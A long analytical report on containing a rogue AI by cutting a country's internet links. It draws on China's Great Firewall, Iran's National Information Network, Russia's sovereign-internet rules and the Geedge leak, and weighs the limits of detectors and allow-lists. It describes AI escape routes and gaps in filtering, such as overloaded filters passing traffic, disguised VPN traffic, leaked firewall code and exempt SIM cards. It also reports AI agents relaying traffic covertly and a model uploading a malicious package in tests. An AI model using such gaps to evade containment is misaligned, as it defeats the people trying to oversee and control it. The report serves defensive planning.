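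The oldest method is to forge DNS answers, which *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) traces to 2002. A device at the border detects lookups of banned names and sends back a false address, much as Iran's filters do. In *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues looked up a million of the world's most popular domains from Guangzhou and Nanjing and received forged answers for 7,821.

The firewall also blocks certain numerical addresses, which affects every program, including one that never uses the DNS. But unrelated websites often share an address, and a banned service can move to a new one. Russia's regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram by address in 2018 and failed, according to Re: Russia's April 2026 analysis *The Second War with Telegram*.

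A firewall can also filter traffic by the name of the requested site. Encryption hides the content of a web page, but at the start of most encrypted connections the browser sends the site's name in readable form, because one server may host many sites. If the name is on the firewall's blocklist, the firewall sends both computers a forged reset, a message that normally means the other side is ending the connection, and both computers close it.

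In July 2024, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues tested China's firewall with 10,000 popular domains. It blocked about 479 of them when the connection started in China but only 411 when it started abroad. It blocked google.com and docker.com, a site used by programmers, only when the connection started in China. This suits censorship, which aims to control what people in China can reach. A filter against an AI abroad would have to be at least as strict with incoming connections as with outgoing ones.

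China has since extended the method to QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic that encrypts even the opening packets. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found that the firewall has decrypted these packets at scale since April 2024 to read the site's name. The extra computing makes the blocking less effective even under moderate traffic. They also found that outsiders could abuse the system to block some traffic between China and other countries, so a rogue AI might be able to use it to disrupt China's own connections.

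The hardest traffic to classify is encrypted from the first byte and contains no readable name. Many tools for evading censorship use this kind of traffic. China began blocking it in November 2021, as Wu, Sippe and colleagues describe in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. The firewall examined the first packet of data in a connection, let it through if it resembled plain text or ordinary web encryption, and treated the rest as suspect. After blocking a connection, it also blocked new connections between the same computer and the same service for three minutes.

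These rules would have blocked about 0.6% of ordinary connections if applied to all traffic. The censors limited this overblocking by applying them only to popular data centres, which left 98% of the foreign addresses in the researchers' test unaffected. Even for those data centres, the firewall blocked only about a quarter of suspect connections. Wu, Sippe and colleagues later reported that this blocking ended on March 15, 2023, though other forms of proxy detection continue.

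Concentrating on data centres would also make sense against an AI, because the largest models need them. Blocking a quarter of connections frustrates people who use a circumvention tool to read foreign news every day, but it would not make sense against an AI, which would have about a three in four chance of getting through on its first attempt.

### Seventy-four minutes in August 2025

On August 20, 2025, China's Great Firewall disrupted encrypted web traffic between China and the rest of the world, whatever site people were trying to reach. The disruption lasted from about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time, according to Wu (2025), *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*. It affected port 443, the number that usually marks packets as encrypted web traffic. Ports 80 (unencrypted pages) and 22 (remote logins) kept working. TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the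 global internet for an hour* reports that the disruption affected services that rely on servers outside China, including Apple's and Tesla's.

It is unclear whether this was deliberate. The three forged resets in each group differed slightly, while the most similar known device sends three identical ones. Wu concluded that the cause was either a new device or a known one in a new or faulty configuration. It happened when most people in China were asleep, which would fit a test or a botched update.

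Either way, the event shows that filtering equipment can go from blocking selected sites to blocking nearly all encrypted web traffic without anyone withdrawing a route. But China was much less isolated than TechRadar's headline suggests. Remote logins, which intruders often use to control a server they have broken into, still worked. The opening packet of a connection from abroad also still reached the Chinese server, and only the server's reply triggered the resets.

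Forged resets work only if the computers at both ends respond to them normally. Web browsers can be relied on to do so, but software that an AI controls may not. A government trying to contain an AI would do better to discard the packets at the gateway.

### Cutting off one region

China went much further in Xinjiang, a far-western region with more than 20 million people. After deadly riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, in July 2009, the authorities cut off nearly all internet access across the region for ten months. Some local websites stayed available, and officials reopened two state news sites in late December before restoring general access in May 2010. Xinjiang went from a near-total cut to a very short allow-list, as Iran did 16 years later.

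The purpose was to control unrest, but the case is relevant to containment because the boundary was inside a country. If investigators knew that all the AI's copies in the country were in one province, a government could try to separate that province from the others, which would disrupt far fewer people than a domestic blackout.

Since 2023, Henan, China's third most populous province, has also had its own firewall, which inspects traffic leaving the province, even when it is going to another part of China. Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025) reports that this firewall blocked 4.2 million domains during a study, compared with 741,542 for the national system. Many of these blocks came from crude rules that covered whole domain endings, such as the .com.au used by Australian businesses. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues found no such firewall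 in the six other places they tested. Henan's would be little use for keeping an AI out, because it doesn't inspect traffic coming into the province, but it shows that filtering at a provincial boundary is technically possible.

### Filtering equipment for sale

Other governments can now buy similar equipment. The Chinese company Geedge Networks sells filtering systems at home and abroad. Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded it in 2018. On September 11, 2025, a hacktivist group published 572 gibibytes of files from the company and a related laboratory. According to Sheffey and colleagues, the files show deployments in China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia.

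The main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device for large telecommunications operators. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, it can scan, filter or block almost all the internet traffic in a country, and companion software lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs) and issue new blocking rules. The campaign group Justice For Myanmar alleges that the country's military government has the gateway in 26 data centres and uses it to monitor about 33.4 million users. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* summarises these allegations and notes that a national cybersecurity centre manages the devices centrally.

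With such a device on every cross-border link, a government could close the border with one instruction instead of calling each operator. The same equipment can also filter traffic using a list of what to allow or a list of what to block. The leaked files describe a mobile network in Quanzhou, China, where Geedge's software had both kinds of rules.

The drawback is that anyone who breaks into the central system could read or block much of the country's traffic. The leak of Geedge Networks' firewall source code may have made this easier. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first published analysis of the code of a core component of a national censorship system. It will help people who build tools to get around censorship, but an AI could search the same code for weaknesses. A country that bought the equipment for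 containment would therefore have to assume that the AI knew how it worked.

### What a filter could catch

Filtering would be most useful once investigators had specific information, such as the addresses of servers the AI was using, which operators could then block. As in the Code Red simulations, the list of addresses would be hard to keep up to date, and an AI that expected to lose servers could prepare others.

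Without such leads, operators would have to recognise the AI by its behaviour. But an agent that reads web pages, rents a server and logs in with a stolen password makes much the same connections as an office worker. Encryption hides what the agent sends, though operators can still see the addresses, usually the site's name, the timing and the amount of data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through an application hosted by another company, which at a border would have resembled visits to a legitimate service. Looking for signs of automation would not help much either, because businesses run huge numbers of automated programs, including their own AI agents.

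A filter is most likely to notice an AI's weights, because they are so large. Operators could hold up any transfer of more than, say, ten gigabytes from an unfamiliar foreign server. This would also catch backups, films and scientific data, but a list of exceptions might be manageable. The size limit would not stop a small program that directs a model already in the country, or messages between copies of the AI.

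A government could also try to read encrypted traffic. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has issued its own security certificates, the files that browsers use to check a site's identity before encrypting a connection. Re: Russia argues that this lets the regulator read connections that users believe are private, although the certificates work properly only with Russian browsers. An AI would have no reason to accept these certificates in its own programs. The inspection system would also collect other people's passwords and bank details in one place, where a capable AI might be able to steal them.

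### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a billion connections cross a country's border every day and a rogue AI makes 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 99% of the AI's connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would correctly flag 990 connections a day, along with almost a million innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

In general, if *b* is the share of connections that are hostile (the base rate), *d* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* the share of ordinary connections that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

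$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here *b* is one in a million, so even a small false alarm rate *f* produces far more false alarms than real detections. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

| Hostile connections per day | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% | 10 |
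| 100,000 | 99,000 | 999,900 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 999,000 | 50% | 10,000 |

The table shows that the alarms become trustworthy only once the AI is very active, and by then thousands of its connections are getting through.

The burden of false alarms depends on what officials do with them. If analysts spent five minutes on each, a million alarms a day would keep more than 10,000 people busy full time. If the system automatically blocked every flagged connection, it would interrupt one ordinary connection in 1,000, and many people would just reload the page. Censors can tolerate that, and a government facing a dangerous AI probably could too.

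The ten missed connections a day are the bigger problem for containment, because any one of them might carry a stolen password out of the country or new instructions in. If the detector caught or missed each connection independently, it would have about a 0.004% chance of stopping all 1,000 on a given day. It would need a 99.93% chance of catching each one to have an even chance of stopping them all.

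Real detectors have performed poorly under much easier conditions. For *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (2024), Wails, Sullivan and colleagues collected more than 60 million connections on a university's wireless network, including some they made themselves with tools for getting around censorship. They first tested a leading method for recognising such tools. When half the connections came from the tools, 97% of the method's alarms were real, but when only one in 1,000 did, just 3% were. At the example's rate of one in a million, the method would produce roughly 32,000 false alarms for every real one.

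They then avoided much of the problem by combining the evidence from all connections to the same server, rather than judging each connection separately. The improved system identified every server that the tools used after at most 38 connections per server, and it raised no false alarms. This is the best evidence that filtering could work against an AI, since copies of the AI that kept contacting one server abroad might reveal that server in the same way.

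However, the researchers trained their system on examples of the traffic they wanted to find, and nobody has a comparable collection for a rogue AI. Logs from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach could be a start, but a different model might behave differently. The system also needs time to gather evidence. A person who uses a tool every day soon makes thirty-eight connections, but an AI might need fewer than that to install a copy of itself. An AI that spread its activity over many servers would also leave less evidence at each.

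### Block-lists and allow-lists

The Great Firewall's filtering by name or address relies on a block-list, which lets through anything not listed. An allow-list instead blocks anything that has not been approved, so it would stop the first connection to an AI's server abroad even if nobody had heard of that server. Operators only need to check whether a connection is approved, rather than judge whether it is hostile, so the base rate of hostile connections no longer matters.

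Iran has gone furthest in applying this to a whole population. After the near-total cut of January 8, 2026, it did not simply restore the old connections. Filterwatch describes a "blocked-by-default" system with two kinds of exception:

- Some foreign services became available to ordinary users. Google Search returned on the main mobile networks on January 17, while Gmail and Google Meet were still blocked or barely worked.
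- Some users received wider access. Newsrooms and selected businesses were reconnected from January 16. Officials and other favoured people had "white SIM cards", which give a phone unrestricted internet access and which Iran had introduced long before the crisis.

Approving people is much more dangerous for containment than approving services, because an approved person's device can reach any foreign server, while an approved service opens a path to only one set of them. If Iran had 10,000 phones with unfiltered access and an AI had broken into one in 1,000, the AI would have ten unfiltered connections out of the country. The phones' owners would also be officials and journalists, whose devices are already attractive targets. A government worried about an AI should approve particular services for particular machines, such as a bank's connection to a foreign payment system, and give nobody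 general access.

Russia has the equipment to enforce an allow-list but had not applied one to the whole internet by April 2026. Its "sovereign internet" law required every provider to install filtering devices (TSPU, from the Russian initials) that the regulator controls centrally, and the rollout was complete by 2023. Since June 2025, the authorities have repeatedly imposed temporary mobile internet shutdowns in many parts of the country. Re: Russia sees these shutdowns partly as tests of lists of approved sites, but it considered a Russian internet limited entirely to such sites still some way off.

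The Russian devices also sometimes let traffic through unchecked when they are overloaded, which would be a serious fault in an AI emergency. Blocked services such as WhatsApp then start working again. In 2025 the devices could handle 382 terabits per second, which was supposed to be enough for all the country's traffic, but by mid-March 2026 industry sources were saying that they could not keep up, partly because of the effort to block Telegram and VPNs. Letting traffic through is a reasonable choice for a censor who doesn't want to bring down the economy. But a filter meant to contain an AI would have to block everything when overloaded, even if this caused occasional blackouts.

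An allow-list also has gaps. Some Russian VPN services already disguise their traffic as visits to approved sites. Deciding whether to allow access to software libraries is especially hard. Programmers need them to repair and update systems, including those the AI has attacked, but a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to one during Anthropic's tests. A government could copy the most important packages to a domestic server and have people check new versions before adding them.

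### What an allow-list costs

The main drawback of allowing only approved traffic is that it blocks everything nobody thought to approve. On February 12, more than two weeks after Iran had begun restoring broader access, traffic was still at 58.9% of its pre-shutdown level, according to Filterwatch. YouTube use had not meaningfully recovered. If the billion daily connections in the example fell by the same proportion, about 411 million would be lost, compared with the one million that the imperfect detector would interrupt by mistake. The comparison is rough because the Iranian figure measures traffic volume rather than the number of connections, and some people may have stayed offline for other reasons.

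Large services would probably be on the approved list from the start. Small exporters with a few foreign customers, scientists who use specialised databases, and families with relatives abroad would lose more. A government could let people apply for additions, but every approval would take staff time and create another possible path for the AI.

The list also takes time to prepare. Iran already had the technology for tiered access and experience using it, yet Google Search took nine days to return after the cut. On January 25 and 26, traffic was still returning and disappearing several times a day, which Filterwatch attributes to officials adjusting the filters as they went. A government could draw up a short list in advance, covering payments, medical supplies, aviation and security updates, and test whether each service works when all other foreign connections are blocked. In an AI emergency,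 it could start with a complete cut and open those connections one at a time, after checking the machines at the domestic end.

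## Keeping domestic services running behind the cut

Once a government cuts the country's foreign internet connections, hospitals, shops and power companies have to rely on computer systems inside the country. Many services that seem domestic also depend on systems abroad. A patient in Hamburg might book an appointment at a clinic two streets away through a website that keeps its data in Ireland and checks logins on servers in the United States. If Germany cut its foreign connections, the booking would fail. Russia and Iran have spent years trying to remove dependencies like these, with mixed results.

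### What has to be in the country

The table lists what a national network needs to work on its own, roughly in the order users would notice each item missing.

| What the network needs | What users see if it is only abroad | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between domestic operators | Some domestic sites time out, but only for customers of certain providers | At once |
| Cloud hosting | Domestic sites and apps don't load, or load but refuse logins | At once |
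| Payment processing | Card terminals decline, online checkouts fail | At once |
| Name servers | "Site not found", even if the server is in the same city | Minutes to two days, as stored answers run out |
| Software updates | Nothing at first, though phones and servers miss security fixes | Days to weeks |
| Time signals | One-time login codes stop working | Weeks |
| Security certificates | Browser warnings that a site is not secure | From about a month |

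Routing is a problem because traffic between two operators in the same country may pass through a foreign exchange point if they have no direct link. UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic* quotes Leonid Konik of ComNews Research, who says that Russian routes often pass through other countries, which makes it extremely difficult to separate domestic from international traffic in real time. After a cut, a customer of one provider might be able to open a hospital's website while a neighbour with another provider could not.

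On March 20, 2025, users across Russia lost access to many websites, including Russian ones. According to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), researchers traced the outage to a centrally imposed block on Cloudflare IP addresses. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, blamed the foreign servers that Russian services relied on. Under either explanation, Russian sites failed because part of their infrastructure belonged to an American company, even though Russia had begun preparing for isolation more than five years earlier.

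Hosting services in a foreign provider's data centre inside the country would only partly protect them. The machines would stay on the domestic side of the cut, but the systems that check logins, start new servers and verify licences may be abroad, so customers might be unable to reach their data even though it is intact.

Card payments can cross the border even when the shop and both banks are domestic, if the card company approves transactions abroad. Russia removed this dependency after sanctions in 2014 by setting up a national system to process domestic payments. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working inside Russia. But card terminals still need a connection. In March 2026, an outage in Moscow disabled public toilets that accepted only cards, according to Adevărul's *Cum a tăiat principalul serviciu secret de la Moscova internetul*,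 citing the Financial Times.

Domain name lookups are easier to keep working than payments. A lookup for a German address starts at a root server, which refers it to the servers for names ending in .de. Many countries have copies of the root servers, but under the standard settings a copy that loses contact with its source stops answering after a week, so engineers would have to override this setting or load the data themselves. A German shop with a .com address would also need a domestic copy of the .com directory, which an American company runs.

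Certificates fail later because browsers carry their own list of trusted issuers and can check an existing certificate without contacting anyone abroad. But renewing a certificate requires contacting its issuer, which is often foreign. Many sites use certificates that last 90 days and renew them with about 30 days left. The first of these would expire about a month into a cut, and nearly all would have expired after three months, roughly the length of Iran's second shutdown of 2026.

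Keeping clocks accurate is the smallest problem. Many mobile networks and power companies get the time from satellite navigation signals, which arrive by radio and so are not affected by a cut in the cables. Ordinary computers get the time from servers on the internet. Without those, a typical clock drifts by about a second a day, so it would take weeks for login codes that change every 30 seconds to stop working. A few time servers inside the country would be enough to prevent this.

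Missing software updates would do the most harm in an AI emergency, although users would not notice at first. With each day that passed without security fixes, copies of the AI already in the country would be able to break into more machines. The missed fixes might also include some from foreign companies that had studied the same attack. The checked domestic copies proposed for software libraries would work for updates too.

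A single service may depend on many components, and nearly all of them have to be inside the country for it to keep running. Suppose a hospital's booking system relies on eight outside components, each with a 90% chance of working without foreign connections. If the chances are independent, all eight work only 43% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, all eight would work 92% of the time. The last few foreign dependencies are hard to find from documentation alone, which is the best argument for testing.

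### What Russia's law requires

Russia's "sovereign internet" law, Federal Law No. 90 of May 1, 2019, is officially meant to keep the Russian internet working if somebody abroad cuts it off. Its explanatory memorandum cites the "aggressive nature" of the 2018 American cyber strategy, according to *Country Focus Report* (Markovski and Trepykhalin, 2021), written for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS. Russia's preparations for a foreign cutoff would also help it survive a cut that its own government ordered.

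The law amended two existing laws, on communications and on information. Most of it took effect on November 1, 2019. Besides requiring providers to install the filtering devices described earlier, it created a national DNS and let Roskomnadzor manage the country's networks centrally during a threat. Internet Governance Project's *A closer look at the sovereign Runet law* (2019) adds that the organisations the law covers must take part in regular exercises.

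Since January 2021, Russian internet providers have had to use the national DNS, which is meant to keep Russian domain names working if the root servers, whose operators are outside Russia, stop responding. The authorities said it had a million daily users by July 2022, few for a country of more than 140 million people. In *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, Epifanova (2020) expected a national DNS to make sense only if Russia was completely isolated for a long time, and thought the country would probably lose the use of the global DNS, but so far the two have run side by side.

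The national DNS may have passed one real test. In January 2024, users across Russia could not open sites with Russian domain endings. The body that manages those endings blamed an update to the DNS security system, which lets computers verify that an answer is genuine. Officials said that providers using the national DNS were unaffected, and urged everyone else to switch. Human Rights Watch reports no independent check of this claim. That May, Roskomnadzor said the national DNS would keep connecting people even when the security check failed. This keeps sites reachable but makes it easier for an attacker to send people to a false address, a risk that outweighs the benefit if the attacker is an AI inside the country.

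Russia has had more trouble with its state certificates, which it introduced after sanctions led some foreign issuers to stop serving Russian sites. By 2025, only two commonly used browsers, Yandex and Atom, trusted them. In February 2023, customers who tried to pay online through Sberbank, the country's largest bank, saw messages asking them to install the state certificate. The parliament and the security service avoided the problem by running their websites without encryption.

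Central management deals with the routing problem directly. Under the 2019 rules, as Epifanova describes them, operators may not send domestic traffic through foreign networks once Roskomnadzor takes over, and must exchange it at points the regulator monitors. Owners of lines that cross the border must also report each line's purpose and equipment. These reports come close to the register of cross-border links that Germany or the United States would need.

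Russia has also made its networks easier to control by reducing their number. The number of valid telecommunications licences, including those for broadcasting, fell from 53,538 in May 2016 to 26,229 in April 2025. In January 2024 the fee for an internet provider's licence rose from 7,500 roubles to 1 million. Seven companies now manage more than half of the country's internet addresses, and state-owned Rostelecom alone has a quarter. But a fault at one of these companies affects more people.

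### The rules in force in 2026

The Russian Government's Decree 1667, *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования* (2025), sets rules for central management of the public communications network. The rules took effect on March 1, 2026, and run until March 1, 2032. They replaced a 2020 decree and bind telecommunications operators, internet exchange points, owners of cross-border lines, hosting companies and anyone else with an autonomous system number.

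Each of these has to name an official who receives instructions. Roskomnadzor sets the deadline for each instruction and can send it by any method that confirms receipt, including a phone call. Anyone who cannot comply must report that. The regulator also has to approve a response plan for every threat on its list, in agreement with the digital ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB). A government that wanted to cut the country off within hours would need similar arrangements.

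The decree would also cover a rogue AI with little reinterpretation. One of the threats it lists is a computer attack on communications networks, whether deliberate or not, so officials would not have to decide who or what was responsible. The list also includes access to banned information, so the government can use the same emergency powers for ordinary censorship. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) argues that centralised control of the network is what allowed censorship to expand so much after 2022.

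Under the decree, the ministry, Roskomnadzor or the FSB can identify a threat, and Roskomnadzor can take control once it has added the threat to its list. Roskomnadzor may consult an expert commission if using the filtering devices could break the internet, but it does not have to. Rodeheffer, in *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*, instead writes that a committee of all three bodies will decide.

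The decree's measures include changing routes and reconfiguring equipment. They do not include disconnecting the country, though changing enough routes would have that effect. Two senior members of the parliamentary committee on information policy have denied that Russia plans to disconnect. A third member of parliament said Russia would disconnect only if there were interference in the September 2026 elections, and then temporarily.

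### What the Russian tests have shown

There is no good evidence that all of Russia has ever been disconnected from the global internet. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven drills since December 2019. Officials have claimed success, but they have not disclosed the drills' procedures or results, and have consistently failed to publish the yearly schedule the law requires. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and users' complaints.

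The first problems occurred in the Urals in autumn 2019 but were not reported until the following February. The Moscow Times' *Glitches Mar Russia's Internet Isolation Test* (2020) relays a report by the news site RBC on what providers had told the government. Technicians installed filtering equipment across the region in August and September and switched it on for short periods in November. Five providers reported slow connections, poor signals or temporary outages, and at least three had no trouble. At least one could not block Telegram. The trial tested the filters and showed little about whether Russian services could work while cut off from the global internet.

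The official drill of December 2019 also covered less than its reputation suggests. It ended on December 23, and its listed subject was the security of mobile communications and internet-connected devices. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* reports that it took place over several days on specially designated networks. The deputy communications minister said it showed that agencies and operators were ready. But according to a presentation by his ministry, a simulated intruder succeeded in 62.5% of attacks through one protocol that phone networks use to communicate with each other, and 50% through another.

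Four drills were due in 2020. The government postponed two because of the pandemic and cancelled a third because the legislation was not ready. In January 2021, Markovski and Trepykhalin still listed the fourth, on attacks that exploit weaknesses in BGP, as pending.

The strongest claim concerns the test of June 15 to July 15, 2021. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia 'Successfully Disconnected' From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021), one of RBC's unnamed sources said it "tested the capabilities of physically disconnecting" the Russian internet, and another said officials had provisionally judged it successful. Rostelecom and the four big mobile operators reportedly took part. The Kremlin confirmed that tests had taken place but did not describe them.

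RBC also reported that ordinary users noticed no disruption. That makes a real national disconnection very unlikely, because even a short one would have cut tens of millions of people off from YouTube, Google and every other foreign service. The operators probably tested procedures or disconnected limited parts of their networks.

The North Caucasus test of December 2024 is much better documented. People in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign sites and messaging apps, and most VPNs did not work. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) cites measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks, which put the disruption in Dagestan at about 24 hours. Several local providers attributed the disruption to Roskomnadzor's drill, and one said it could do nothing about it.

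Roskomnadzor said it was testing whether Russian infrastructure could keep important foreign and domestic services running despite deliberate interference from outside. By that standard the test went badly, because some services of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, stopped working, and some people could not order a taxi through its app. It is unclear whether Yandex depended on something abroad or the filters blocked it by mistake. A national cut would probably do more damage, because Yandex's servers are mostly outside the North Caucasus and presumably kept their foreign connections during the test.

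No isolation drill from 2025 or 2026 is documented as well as that one. The nearest equivalents are tests of the approved list. According to the Financial Times, the Moscow outage in March 2026 followed a government test of blocking every site not on the list. Officials attributed the blackouts to security, but Chatham House, in *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026), considers them consistent with an effort to refine the mechanics of isolation. The ministry promised that voice calls, Wi-Fi and approved sites would keep working during restrictions on mobile internet in central Moscow from October 27 to 29. Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*, writes that the list includes government sites, Russian social media, banks and online marketplaces.

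These mobile shutdowns have the same weakness as the regional drill. They cut off customers' phones but leave banks' servers with their fixed lines and foreign connections, so a bank that depends on a foreign cloud would pass such a test and still fail in a national cut.

### Iran's National Information Network

Iran has done what Russia has only rehearsed. Its National Information Network (NIN) carried domestic services through most of the wartime shutdown of 2026.

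Madory helped to map the network from the inside in 2012, when Iran was starting to build it. Iranian operators were using a large block of addresses, all beginning with 10, that is reserved for private use. Homes and companies everywhere use such addresses internally, and the public internet does not carry traffic to them. Iranian operators routed the block between their networks, so machines in different parts of the country could communicate using addresses that were unreachable from abroad.

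This arrangement would help against an AI abroad, which could not open a connection to a machine that has only a private address. But a computer connected to both networks could still pass instructions between them, and the arrangement would not separate copies of the AI already inside the country. The block also has only about 16.8 million addresses, too few to give every device its own in a country of about 90 million people. The network may have changed a good deal since 2012.

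ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) describes a programme to build large domestic data centres, promote Iranian apps and require popular domestic services to move their data onto the national infrastructure. The government has justified this as a way to improve speed and save foreign currency, but ASL19 considers political control the overriding purpose. The hosting requirement matters most for isolation because it removes the dependence on foreign infrastructure that did so much damage to Russian sites in 2025.

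Foreign monitors could not measure how well the NIN worked during the war because their test packets could not get in. But a prominent supporter of the government wrote in early April that banking, video streaming and ride-hailing apps were all running, and ASL19's rebuttal to him agrees that domestic services stayed up. Neither gives figures on how often those services failed.

Iranians lost access to Google Search, Wikipedia, Microsoft's services and GitHub, where programmers around the world share code. The state had tried and failed to build a search engine, so Iranians had little to replace Google with. Losing GitHub would do harm more slowly, as developers became unable to fetch the components they needed for repairs.

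Domestic services fared worse in January 2026. Madory reports long disruptions to domestic communications, including the NIN itself, and Iran also blocked international phone calls. Haste may have caused the disruptions, as Project Ainita thought, but they may also have been intentional, because the government was putting down protests and had reason to stop Iranians from communicating with each other. If they were accidental, then after almost 20 years of work, a hurried cut at the border could still bring down the network it was supposed to spare.

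### Could a country that relies on foreign clouds do the same?

A country such as Germany or Britain could copy some parts of these systems quickly. Russia's providers had to start using the national DNS 20 months after the law was signed, and the filtering equipment took about three years to install. Moving services to domestic hosting takes longer. Russia already had large internet companies and still had not finished after five years. Iran has needed nearly 20 years, even with a government that could order companies to move. Judging by these cases, a country that runs much of its economy on American clouds would probably need at least a decade to match Iran.

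A government preparing for an AI emergency may not need a domestic network as complete as Iran's. Iran built its network for shutdowns that last months, whereas an emergency cut against an AI might last days. Over a few days, certificates and clocks hardly matter, and the urgent needs are domain name lookup, domestic routing, payments and a limited number of essential systems. A government that started now could perhaps have those ready in three to five years, but this is a guess, because no country has tried preparing only for a short cut.

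Hospitals and power companies could normally use foreign clouds but keep a simpler backup system in the country, with a recent copy of the data and its own logins. A doctor who can see patients' medicines and allergies can manage for a week without the booking system. Governments could also require cloud companies to show that their domestic data centres keep running and accepting logins when foreign links are disconnected. Exempting foreign clouds from the cut would be cheaper than either measure, but an AI that had rented or stolen computing power might well be running in the same cloud.

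Much of this can be done without giving the state the kind of control Russia has. The root directory is public, so every provider can keep its own copy, and the country doesn't need a single national DNS from which officials can delete YouTube. Germany already has certificate companies that the main browsers trust. Spreading these functions over several organisations also means that an AI inside the country has no single central system to attack.

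Skilled staff may be harder to find than equipment. Rodeheffer reports that Russian government agencies were short of IT specialists after many had emigrated or gone to the front, and that demand for them rose by 45% in 2024. During a cut, the same people would have to keep improvised systems running, look for copies of the AI and help users whose software had stopped working.

Only a real disconnection would reveal the dependencies that nobody had listed. A democracy could start by cutting one hospital's or bank's foreign connections for an hour on a Sunday morning and publishing what broke, before trying a whole region. The tests would have to cut off servers as well as users, which Russia's regional and mobile tests do not seem to have done.

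## Checking that the cut holds, and deciding when to lift it

While the country runs on its own networks, engineers must check whether any traffic still crosses the border. The usual ways of measuring a shutdown are poor at finding the last few working connections, which are the ones that matter for containing an AI. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared three of these methods for Iran's 2026 shutdowns: routing tables, a commercial internet scan, and their own test packets.

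### What outsiders could see of Iran's cut

The routing tables showed neither the cut nor the reconnection, because Iran had left its routes in place. When Iran lifted the wartime cut on May 26, the share of its address blocks in the tables rose from 85.9% to 86.1%.

The scan came from Censys, a company that contacts addresses across the whole internet every day and lists the machines that reply. In early January it listed about 935,000 machines in Iran. From late March to early April the figure settled at 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% of normal. The lowest count was 9,873, on March 18. But Censys keeps a machine on its list for up to 72 hours after it stops replying, and 6,170 of those entries were waiting for removal, so only about 3,700 machines were still answering.

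Censys also listed about 3 million Iranian machines that did not exist. After each shutdown ended, its count climbed to about 3.6 times the level of early January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka queried all 256 addresses in each of 20 blocks, using a standard message that devices on a home network send to find each other. In tests from four of their five locations, about 93% of the addresses replied, always with the same 46 bytes. Even addresses that networks reserve and never give to a machine replied. When they asked for a name that doesn't exist, the addresses did not reply. The researchers concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was sending fake replies.

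False replies could make a government see a leak that isn't there or miss a real one. During the wartime cut, the Censys count rose from about 11,000 on April 6 to 73,000 on May 19. Nearly all of the increase came from false replies, but it looked like a growing leak, and a real leak could have gone unnoticed among them. It is safer to count only machines that return something specific to a working service, such as a web page or a login prompt.

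The researchers sent their own test packets from five cities to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks. In April, between 96.5% and 97.4% of the addresses did not reply. An address may fail to reply because it is unused or behind a firewall, so this method is better for detecting changes than for measuring how complete a cut is. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* similarly reports that about 3% of another project's test packets still got replies during the January cut, either from approved users or because of measurement errors.

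### The machines that stayed visible

Some machines appeared on the Censys list on at least 12 of 14 days when the wartime cut was deepest. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka checked whether the routes to those machines' networks passed through Iran's gateways.

| Network | Machines that stayed visible | Routes through Iran's gateways |
|---|---|---|
| MCCI, mobile operator | 2,484 | 100% |
| HostIran, hosting company | 1,228 | 100% |
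| TCI and DCI, state telecoms | 737 | 100% |
| TIC, the state gateway company | 186 | 100% |
| Irancell, mobile operator | 69 | 100% |
| SabaIdea, video services | 779 | 77% |
| ArvanCloud, cloud company | 1,024 | 2% |
| SGHL1, Batterflyai and FrostyHosting | 626 | 0% |

About two-thirds of these machines stayed reachable even though they were behind the gateways. Most were part of the equipment that runs the country's networks, and ordinary household connections were not prominent among them. These exceptions are bad for containment because an AI that broke into a mobile operator's central systems from abroad could reach far more of the country than one that broke into somebody's laptop.

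Nearly a quarter of the machines had never been behind the gateways. The last three networks in the table reach the internet through foreign companies, and only the databases that match addresses to countries place them in Iran. ArvanCloud is Iranian, but foreign users reach it almost entirely through its sites abroad. Five of SabaIdea's 15 address blocks are on the network of a British content delivery company. A government that found such "survivors" in a scan could waste hours looking for a leak in its own gateway. It would still have to ask each company whether a private line connects its foreign and domestic machines, because a scan can't show that.

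### Testing from the inside

All these measurements came from abroad and showed whether machines in Iran replied to unsolicited messages. A scan would miss a phone with an exempt SIM card, which can open any foreign site but normally doesn't reply to such messages. It would also miss a computer that sends packets out but receives nothing back, as some Egyptian machines did in 2011.

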